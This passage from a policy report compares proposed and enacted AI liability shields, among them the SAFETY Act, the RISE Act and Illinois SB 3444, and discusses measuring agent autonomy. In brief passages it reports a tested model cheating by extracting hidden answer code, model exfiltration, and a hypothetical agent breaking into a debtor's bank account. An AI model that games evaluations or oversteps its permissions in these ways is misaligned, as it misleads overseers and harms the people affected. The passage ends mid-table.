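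This presumption is much harder to rebut than the one for expensive mortgages. A borrower can win by showing that the loan was unaffordable, but a victim of terrorism cannot defeat certification by showing that the product was badly designed. Suppose a similar law covered the warehouse agent and required its developer to carry $600,000 of insurance. Designation would limit the wholesaler's recovery to $600,000 of its $1 million loss. Certification would defeat any claim over the agent's design, however poor, unless the developer had lied to the reviewers.

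The Department of Homeland Security's *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2002), which is the text of the law, lists these criteria for designation:

1. The US government has already used the technology, or it has proved substantially useful and effective.
2. It is ready for immediate deployment.
3. The seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable potential liability.
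4. The technology probably won't reach users without the protection.
5. The public would face a significant risk without the technology.
6. Scientific studies, where feasible, support its ability to reduce harm.
7. It would be effective against terrorism.

The fourth criterion addresses a weakness of the mortgage rule, which protected almost every lender for loans they were already making. But DHS can approve a technology that fails any of the criteria, and the first criterion favors products already in use. An award can also cover units the company sold before it applied, when the shield can no longer influence their design.

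### How an application works

A company usually begins with a pre-application, which DHS staff review within about 21 days and then discuss with the company. National Law Review's *SAFETY Act Part III* (2024) advises companies to have outside lawyers lead an internal assessment first, because legal privilege can then keep candid findings out of a later lawsuit. That would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid investigating dangers because they fear creating evidence, but only by keeping that evidence from victims.

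The full application must include evidence that the technology works. For a detector, this typically means detection and false alarm rates measured in realistic conditions, so the maker of an outdoor sensor should have tested it outdoors. A service can rely on results from earlier deployments or on a repeatable process. A lack of scientific studies does not by itself disqualify an application, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs*. For certification, the company must also analyze the product's safety and hazards.

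The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may consult outside experts and conduct its own studies, but the company supplies most of the evidence. According to the DHS *FAQs*, the office that runs the program does not accept product samples and has not adopted technical standards for judging products. A seller with one favorable test and one unfavorable test would be tempted to hide the second, although it could lose the presumption of immunity if a victim proved deliberate deception.

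DHS has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. It can extend the decision period by 45 days without giving a reason. National Law Review reports that reviews were averaging about 170 days in August 2024. A company that DHS turns down has no right of appeal.

An award lasts five to eight years, and the seller can apply to renew it. Expiry affects only new sales, so a detector sold in the final week keeps its protection for as long as anyone uses it, even if terrorists have since learned to evade it.

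Changes to a product caused the most trouble when DHS wrote its rules. An interim rule automatically ended protection if the seller made an unapproved change that could significantly reduce safety or effectiveness. Companies objected that a victim's lawyer might later portray a routine change as significant, and that a service changes a little with every new site. The American Bar Association proposed that any loss of protection apply only to future sales.

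DHS largely gave in, and since 2006 a seller has had to report a change only if the product no longer fits the description in its award. If DHS does not respond within 60 days, the change counts as approved. Protection never ends automatically or retroactively, and changes a customer makes without the seller's consent do not affect it.

### What companies have sought protection for

DHS approved six technologies in the program's first sixteen months, from October 2003 to February 2005, and then 68 in about fourteen months. The statute did not change, so the increase probably came from how DHS ran the program. Companies had complained that the application was so burdensome that only large firms could complete it. Approvals later passed 1,000, according to *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*.

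The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* includes ten awards from May and June 2025. Half went to security programs for particular sites, including One World Trade Center and the Philadelphia Eagles' stadium. The others included mail screening for the department, software for finding weak points in a building's security, and a system to protect rail tunnels under the Hudson River from bombs.

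A "technology" under the act is therefore often a combination of guards, cameras and written procedures. The Eagles' program follows the National Football League's best practices, so the stadium might well have had similar security without the act. But DHS asks for evidence of effectiveness before it protects such a program, whereas some judges in harassment cases accepted a signed handbook.

These approvals don't show that the act changed what companies built. In 2006, DHS forecast that more technologies would reach the market but warned that they might be less effective on average, because companies facing heavy liability would concentrate on the products in greatest demand. A lower average need not be bad. Suppose one checkpoint has a detector that catches 90% of bombs, and the act brings a detector that catches 60% to a checkpoint that had none. The average falls to 75%, but the second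 checkpoint is safer.

DHS tentatively concluded that the public would benefit but did not estimate the benefit in dollars. The benefit would also be hard to measure afterwards, because large attacks are too rare to compare their frequency with and without the act. Researchers could instead compare the products of companies that DHS approved with those of companies it rejected, but DHS keeps even applicants' identities confidential.

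### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock opened fire on a concert from a room at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas. He killed 58 people and injured more than 850, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert venue. According to Courthouse News Service, victims accused the company of failing to protect the crowd and pointed out that Paddock had spent several days filling his suite with weapons.

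MGM invoked the SAFETY Act because its security contractor for the festival, Contemporary Services Corporation, had DHS approval. In 2018, before a court had ruled on survivors' claims, MGM sued the survivors, arguing that the act required courts to dismiss those claims. MGM also used the act to move victims' lawsuits from state to federal court, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation* by Munger, Tolles & Olson, the law firm that represented the company.

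A lawyer for hundreds of the victims replied that the act protected the contractor and not MGM, according to Buildings' *MGM and Mandalay Bay Shooting Victims Reach Settlement*. DHS's regulations give MGM some support, since they bar suits against a buyer over how an approved technology performed. But the victims also complained about security at the hotel, and the contractor's job was to guard the festival. A court might have decided that those claims were unrelated to the approved service.

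MGM also needed the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that the shooting was an act of terrorism. Police had found no clear motive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MGM’s lawsuit against Las Vegas shooting victims, explained*, but the statute does not explicitly require a political one. It requires that the act was unlawful, harmed people or property in the United States, and used weapons or methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The secretary could define these requirements further, so neither side could be sure that the law applied.

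No court settled either question. In October 2019 MGM agreed to pay at least $735 million, according to DW's *MGM to pay millions in mass shooting settlement* (2019). The following year a judge approved a settlement of $800 million, of which insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million without admitting liability. Lawyers writing for JD Supra knew of no other case up to then in which a company had used certification as a defense. Companies had been applying for the shield for well over a decade without knowing how a court would treat it.

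MGM invoked the shield by suing the victims, whose lawyer called the lawsuit "the most reprehensible behavior I have ever seen a defendant engage in". An AI developer that sued the victims of a catastrophe could expect a similar reaction.

### What an AI version would need

A SAFETY Act for AI would have two advantages. Reviewers would consider whether a system worked before granting protection, which nobody did for hospitals that claimed the encryption exemption. Required insurance would also help compensate victims when the developer could not otherwise pay.

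However, the act protects defensive products. A bomb detector can fail to stop somebody else's attack, whereas an AI agent can cause the harm itself. The closest AI equivalent would be a tool that monitors agents and blocks dangerous commands. Its maker might earn a few hundred dollars from the warehouse and face a $1 million claim if the tool missed one shutdown. A liability cap could persuade that company to enter the market, but capping the agent developer's liability in the same way would weaken the incentives of the company best able to make the agent safer.

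An AI law would also have to specify which events activate the protection. If an official decided this after each disaster, developers and victims would face the same uncertainty as in Las Vegas. A numerical threshold like the one in the ARCH Act would be more predictable, although the two sides could still argue over whether AI had caused the losses.

The reviewer would have to test the agent under realistic working conditions as well as read the paperwork. Private certification of AI developers would move this work out of government, but the certifiers would still need the skill and access to do it.

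Frequent updates would make the review harder. If the developer updated its agent every month, it would release about five new versions during a 170-day review. Under DHS's rule on modifications, the wording of the award would then help determine which updates needed further review. A description such as "an agent that manages refrigeration under human oversight" would cover almost any update, including one that made the agent far more likely to cut the power. With a precise description, many updates would go back for review, and an overworked agency would approve some of them by missing the 60-day deadline. The developer would also keep its protection if the warehouse operator disabled the confirmation step without the developer's consent.

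DHS has a more cautious option that would suit AI better. It can grant a prototype a temporary designation, normally for no more than 36 months, while the company tests it in the field. DHS can restrict where and how the company uses the prototype, and can withdraw the designation at any time. An AI agency could use similar terms to limit a developer's liability for an agent in ten of a hundred warehouses, study how often managers caught the agent's mistakes, and then decide whether to extend the protection to the other ninety. Developers would get less certainty, but the agency would not have to predict years of use from a single demonstration.

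The insurance requirement could be the hardest part to copy for AI. DHS cannot require more coverage than the world market reasonably offers, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. Because the required coverage also caps the seller's liability, the cap falls when insurers will cover less, and the most unpredictable systems could end up with the lowest caps. If insurers understood the warehouse agent so poorly that they would cover only $100,000, the developer's liability would stop there and the wholesaler would bear the other $900,000.

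An older federal law, Public Law 85-804, lets agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. Congress expected the SAFETY Act to reduce the need for such promises, which saves the government money. But the Act's cap leaves victims to bear losses beyond the insurance, which taxpayers would cover under a government promise.

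## The liability shields legislators have offered AI developers

American legislators have proposed several liability shields for AI developers since 2024, and most require much less of developers than the SAFETY Act does. A developer can typically qualify by publishing documents or by following a risk management process. None of the shields requires a system to have limited autonomy or generality.

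By December 2026, none of the three bills written to block lawsuits by injured people had done so. One had stalled in committee, one had become law only after legislators removed the shield, and one was still pending in Congress.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, to use the bill's full name, would give developers immunity when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client and it makes an error. Before deployment, the developer must publish two documents and keep them up to date:

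- A model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.
- A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include hidden prompts, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance for people whose ratings help train the model.

The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. It may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must justify each redaction in writing.

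Publishing the specification would be a real concession, because a lawyer could find out, for example, that a research tool had hidden instructions to favor its owner's databases. But the bill sets no minimum level of performance. A developer could report that its product recommends the wrong dose one time in fifty and keep its immunity, unless a court considered that reckless.

No agency reviews the documents. The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin card meets the standard if every other company's card is also thin. Employers gained a similar influence over their own legal standard when judges began to accept common harassment policies as proof of care.

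The bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Failing to prevent foreseeable harm is the usual basis of a negligence claim, so the immunity would remove the main claim an injured patient has against a developer. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice and the developer for fraud, recklessness or willful misconduct.

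A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product can fail. It loses its immunity only if a missing update causes harm after that deadline. If a developer learned that its program confuses two drugs, and a patient received the wrong one 20 days later, the patient would apparently have to prove recklessness, even if the developer had not yet warned any doctors.

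The bill requires the product's user to be a learned professional, defined as someone who exercises independent judgment, but it doesn't limit how autonomous the product can be. It covers an AI product's "action" as well as its recommendations, so an agent that files court papers by itself would get the same immunity as a program that drafts them for a lawyer to read. The exemption for clinical software is stricter, since that software has to let a doctor review the basis for each recommendation.

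### Illinois and the hundredth victim

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually known as SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for much larger disasters. It covers "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or helped cause the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the harm must have come from the model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

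The developer qualifies for the shield if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms", published a safety protocol and a transparency report on the model, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the bill does not make the shield depend on following the protocol after release.

The protocol can also commit the developer to very little. It must contain a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. For each threshold, it gives an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do if a model reaches that threshold. The developer must disclose in it whether outsiders will assess the risks, but does not have to arrange an outside assessment.

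A developer with a similar protocol could qualify in other ways, such as accepting the code of practice under the EU's AI Act or letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The evaluation would bring some outside scrutiny, but the agency would not have to find the models safe. Complying with another state's similar law would also count. California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so some companies could probably have qualified in Illinois without doing anything new.

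The threshold for critical harm would, oddly, give developers more protection when their models injure more people. If a model seriously injured 99 people, they could sue its developer for ordinary negligence, but if it injured 100, they would have to prove intent or recklessness. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does the opposite, making developers strictly liable once a disaster is large enough.

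SB 3444 would also give developers a reason to avoid human control. Suppose two AI agents each do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and each causes $2 billion in damage. One acts alone, while the other first gets approval from a person who understands the plan. The bill would protect only the first agent's developer, because the second agent acted with meaningful human intervention. The drafters probably did not intend this, but a developer could lose its shield by including a working confirmation step.

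SB 3444 protects only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing, so it does not favor narrow systems. Aguirre, by contrast, would treat low compute as a reason to protect a developer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, saying that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

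Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. SB 3444 would require victims of a catastrophe to prove intent or recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence.

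The public seemed to agree with the critics. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group described its question as being about an exemption in general, and people might have been more sympathetic to one that companies had to earn.

In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor in SB 3444. It said it had backed the bill for other reasons, including the prospect of consistent national standards, and had been silent about the shield. Miller's column that month describes the earlier backlash, in which Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The bill missed a committee deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois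 General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). From 2028, companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

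Illinois's SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue. Its only safe harbor lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, which must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Illinois requires outside audits of the largest developers without offering them protection from lawsuits in return.

### Private certification in California

California legislators considered a more demanding shield. The March 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have given a developer an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if its AI "was certified by an MRO at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". An MRO, or multistakeholder regulatory organization, would have been a private body approved by the state's attorney general. The defense would not have covered intentional misconduct.

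The SAFETY Act protects products already sold even after their approval expires. The wording about timing avoided this weakness, because a California developer would have lost the defense for injuries that occurred after the certifier withdrew its approval. Certifiers would also have had to specify which updates required a new certificate.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2025), certifiers' plans had to provide for auditing whether developers took "heightened care" and explain how the certifiers would reduce specific risks, including "model autonomy and exfiltration". Exfiltration means that a model, or a copy of it, gets out of the developer's control. The requirement to address these risks is the closest any of the shields came to a condition about autonomy. A strict certifier could have refused to approve agents that took drastic steps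 without human approval, but a lenient one could have accepted a test report.

The committee doubted that the attorney general could keep certifiers strict. The bill did not let the attorney general modify a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organizations were qualified.

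The committee also objected to immunity in general, arguing that the threat of liability makes people act reasonably, and that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning" and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. This objection is strongest if certification is a formality. If the certifier demanded heightened care, its requirements would replace some of the pressure that the shield removed. But a developer with a full defense would still have no legal reason to do more than the certifier required.

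### Ball's case for a bargain

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he proposed his framework for private governance, makes the best case for offering developers liability protection in exchange for oversight. Developers would choose whether to accept oversight by private bodies, so those bodies would have to offer something better than the existing legal system. He thinks protection from unpredictable lawsuits could persuade developers to accept a higher standard of care than the law now imposes.

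He objects that most of those lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so they create few precedents for developers to learn from, and that those that go to trial can produce very different awards for similar injuries. He also estimates that only about half of the compensation reaches victims, while the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. The federal vaccine injury compensation program delivers an estimated 85% to victims. But his proposed shield would not compensate victims of misuse at all, so this comparison supports a compensation fund better than it supports immunity.

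Ball also compares AI with electricity and the telephone. The victims of a telephone scam cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a general AI model has so many uses that its developer should not have to pay for every customer's misuse. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which an electricity company cannot do with its current. Ball also notes that the providers of these older technologies are often heavily regulated, but the oversight he proposes for AI would be optional.

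His shield is narrower than the ones in Illinois and California because it covers only misuse by customers. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding strangers, he writes, the developer "could and likely should" face liability. Certified developers would therefore still have a legal reason to prevent models from acting on their own. SB 3444 would protect the developer in the same situation if the fraud cost people $1 billion and the developer had not been reckless.

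However, misuse can be hard to distinguish from independent action. If a customer tells an agent to recover a debt by any means necessary, and the agent breaks into the debtor's bank account, both the customer's instruction and the agent's choice of method contributed to the crime. The developer would want a court to call this misuse, because the shield would then apply.

### How California dropped the shield

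Legislators first weakened SB 813's affirmative defense to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. They then removed the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill became law on September 9, 2026. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", the new name for the certifiers. At the same time, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second bill, which creates a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

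The bill's supporters changed along with its contents. In April 2025, its listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers opposed it. By July 2026, various AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Removing the shield may have helped win over the safety groups, but legislators had also rewritten much of the rest of the bill.

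Virginia also enacted a framework for independent verification organizations in April 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*).

California will now test Ball's view that developers need legal protection as an incentive to seek verification. Some might pay for it anyway, to reassure customers or insurers or to have evidence of their care if someone sues. If few developers volunteer, that would support his view. Illinois instead made audits compulsory. Ball could object that those auditors will check whether a company obeys the law and follows its own framework, which may be less than the heightened care he wants certifiers to demand.

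Anthropic has moved toward compulsory oversight too. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to airplanes and proposed that the government block the release of any model that failed safety tests. Outside testers would examine four risks, including loss of control. Developers would have to take part to release a model, so the regime would not need a liability shield to attract them.

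### Following a recognized framework

Texas and Colorado have passed AI laws that reward companies for managing risk, much as Ohio does for data security. Both AI laws refer to frameworks from NIST.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging suicide, inciting crime or discriminating unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through feedback or through testing, such as hiring people to attack the system. Discovering the violation in an internal review also qualifies if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognized framework. A developer is also not liable under the act when someone else uses its system for a forbidden purpose.

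Colorado's law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, addressed discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave a defense to companies that found a violation in ways the law specified, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. Companies that met the law's detailed requirements also got a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

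One clear advantage of these defenses over the RISE Act and SB 3444 is that they protect companies for looking for problems. Colorado's version is better because it also requires the company to fix what it finds. The Texas defense has no such condition, although another part of the act gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue.

Only the state attorney general can enforce either law, so the defenses protect companies from penalties but not from ordinary lawsuits. The defenses also do little to change how much a system may do by itself. Companies that follow NIST's framework define who oversees an AI system and measure and manage its risks, but the framework doesn't limit the system's autonomy. A company could document every risk of a fully autonomous agent, accept those risks and still follow the framework.

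### What the conditions reward

| Measure | What the developer must do | Protection | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish a model card and model specification, and document limitations for professionals | Immunity for errors in professional use, except after recklessness or willful misconduct | Nobody in advance | Pending in Congress |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and transparency report, and follow the protocol until release | Immunity for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Nobody in advance, unless the developer chooses federal evaluation | Stalled in May 2026 |
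| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Obtain certification | Affirmative defense to claims for injury and property damage | Private body approved by the state | Became law in September 2026 without the shield |
| Ball's framework | Accept private oversight and meet a higher standard of care | Protection from claims over customers' misuse | Private body overseen by government | Proposal |
| Texas AI act | Find the violation through feedback, testing or a review under a recognized framework | Defense against state penalties | Attorney general, afterwards | In force since January 2026 |
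| Colorado AI act, 2024 version | Find and fix the violation, and follow a recognized framework | Defense against state penalties | Attorney general, afterwards | Passed in 2024, start postponed to June 2026 |

The RISE Act and SB 3444 condition their shields mainly on documents, although SB 3444 also requires a developer to follow its protocol before release. The Texas and Colorado defenses depend on procedures, and Ball's framework and the original SB 813 rely on outside audits. None of these makes a feature of the product itself the condition for a shield, as mortgage law did by banning balloon payments.

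Colorado's 2024 law came closest to rewarding narrow designs, though it did so through limits on which systems it covered rather than through the legal defenses it offered. Its strictest duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, and it excluded those intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded programs that look for patterns in past decisions, unless they were meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. A company could avoid some duties by building a more limited tool. But the exclusions depended on the developer's intent, and the duties they removed concerned discrimination, not accidents or loss of control.

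Of these measures, only the original SB 813 could have defeated the wholesaler's claim over $1 million of spoiled fish. That bill did not require a confirmation step, though its certifier might have. The RISE Act would not apply because the warehouse's night manager is not a learned professional. Ball's shield would not apply because nobody misused the agent. The loss is far too small for SB 3444, and the Texas and Colorado defenses don't affect private lawsuits.

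Legislators may prefer to base liability shields on documents and procedures because they can apply the same condition to a chatbot, a hiring tool and a warehouse agent. A design condition would require legislators to decide what each kind of system should be able to do on its own. Companies also find document requirements easier to accept, since they can keep their existing products.

### The AI LEAD Act

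Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the opposite approach in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what a product does. Federal and state attorneys general could sue too. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid this liability, and states could pass stronger laws.

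The act has no safe harbor. The wholesaler could argue that the agent should have asked before cutting the power, and the developer could not end the case by producing a model card or a certificate. The developer would have a reason to consider every affordable safeguard, including a confirmation step, an alarm or a permanent block on turning off the freezers, but it would not know in advance which ones a court would expect. The act would also keep much of negligence law's uncertainty, because design claims require similar proof.

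It would raise developers' baseline liability, like the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, but it does not direct courts to consider human control. Limited autonomy would matter only if it made the design safer in the particular case.

Illinois SB 3502, a state bill on defective AI designs, takes a similar approach. It went to the Senate's AI and social media committee on February 18, 2026, the same day as SB 3444, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026).

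### Congress after the November elections

Congress had passed neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act by December 2026. Eleven broader AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

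Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027, and their plans point toward more liability. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced systems and on companies' liability. They can build on the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed in October and which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for addressing catastrophic risks from AI (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

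The RISE Act will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. A senator could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. To enact their own bills, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Some Republicans might support those bills, since the AI LEAD Act has a Republican sponsor and senators from both parties have called for holding AI companies liable for rogue hacking.

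A federal liability law could also make a design-based shield more practical, because developers would have more liability to escape. Congress could add conditions on autonomy or generality to such a law, but no shield proposed so far contains tested wording for them.

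## Whether limits on autonomy and generality can be defined, tested and kept

A legislature can reward "narrow" or "passive" systems only if someone can tell which systems qualify. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure autonomy and generality, and often disagree with one another. An auditor can check fairly well what a product is allowed to do on the day of the inspection, but it is much harder to establish what the underlying model could do with other permissions or whether the limits will last.

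### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. The descriptions in this table follow the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts this scale for companies that build their own agents.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs every action | The manager tells the agent which freezer to adjust |
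| 2. Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together | They draw up the night's power schedule together |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent writes the schedule and asks which goods can get warmer |
| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only in specified risky situations | The agent runs the schedule and asks before a shutdown |
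| 5. Observer | The agent has full autonomy and the user can only monitor it | The agent runs everything and the manager reads the log |

The confirmation step puts the warehouse agent at Level 4, the second-highest level. The agent does everything except shutdowns by itself, so an agency might refuse to call it passive even if no customer could turn off the confirmation step. The phrase "direct human involvement and control" in Keep the Future Human fits Levels 1 and 2 better.

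Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. That suits a law meant to steer design, because a developer can limit even a very capable model to Level 1. They also suggest that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" to agents.

However, a statute would have to specify which scale it uses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the published scales, including one by Morris and colleagues that also ends at Level 5. At Level 2 on that scale, an AI system acts only when a person calls on it, while at Feng and colleagues' Level 2, the agent can work independently on multistep tasks. A safe harbor for systems "up to Level 2" would therefore cover quite different products depending on the scale. The sources also disagree about whether any system has reached the top level. *Defining AI Agents* reports that no fully autonomous agents are in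 operation, while Feng and colleagues put two research systems at Level 5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy. They rate generality separately, which makes sense because a robotaxi can drive without help but can't do anything else.

### The length of task a model can complete

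METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, using estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

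By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models could finish, called their time horizon, was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes these figures from coverage of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If a statute defined "passive" as a time horizon below four hours, a developer whose model barely qualified could expect its successor a year later to reach about 40 hours.

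The number is also imprecise. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Under a legal limit of 24 hours, whether the model qualified would depend on how the cheating was scored.

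*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, if as large as the typical difference between people, would also move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Raising the limit tenfold could therefore be a small concession or a very large one, depending on where the limit starts.

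Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their instructions and success criteria are clearer than those of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

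METR warns that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act by itself. Even a perfect measurement would therefore miss what matters most in the warehouse, which is whether the model asks before turning off the cooling. That task is easy enough for a model with a five-minute horizon, while a model with a week-long horizon might be set up to ask first.

Developers normally want high test scores, but a safe harbor would give them a reason to want low ones if they hoped to have a model qualify as weak or passive. They could get low scores by testing the model with poor tools or too little computing time, so the evaluator would have to try hard to bring out the model's best performance.

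### Tools, permissions and the range of tasks

A simpler approach is to list what the agent is connected to and what it may do through each connection. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting an agent's code. An inspector could record whether the warehouse agent can only read the thermometers or can also control the power, and whether it needs approval before doing so.

Counting an AI system's permissions comes closest to measuring the freedom that a safe harbor is supposed to limit, but the count can be misleading because one permission may include nearly all the others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which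 Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing every command.

Generality is harder to measure than permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises one model for filling in tax forms, updating customer records, analyzing scientific data, designing circuit boards and finding an apartment, but no such list could be complete. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's capabilities score, which combines many tests, is 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software tests alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. These scores measure how strong a model is on the tasks tested, but not how many other tasks it can do.

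To prove that a system is narrow, a developer has to show what it cannot do, and testing can only make this likely. Even if a refrigeration controller fails a thousand unrelated tasks, it might still succeed at another, such as writing a poem, which would prove that it isn't narrow.

### One model sold as three products

Suppose a developer sells the same general model in three forms. The chat assistant answers questions on any subject and has no tools. The invoice tool reads suppliers' bills, matches them to orders and pays any bill under $5,000. The open-ended agent has a browser, an email account and a company credit card, and it accepts any instruction.

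| Product | Is the product narrow? | Is the product passive? | Is the model inside narrow or passive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | No | Yes | Neither |
| Invoice tool | Probably | No, because it pays bills by itself | Neither |
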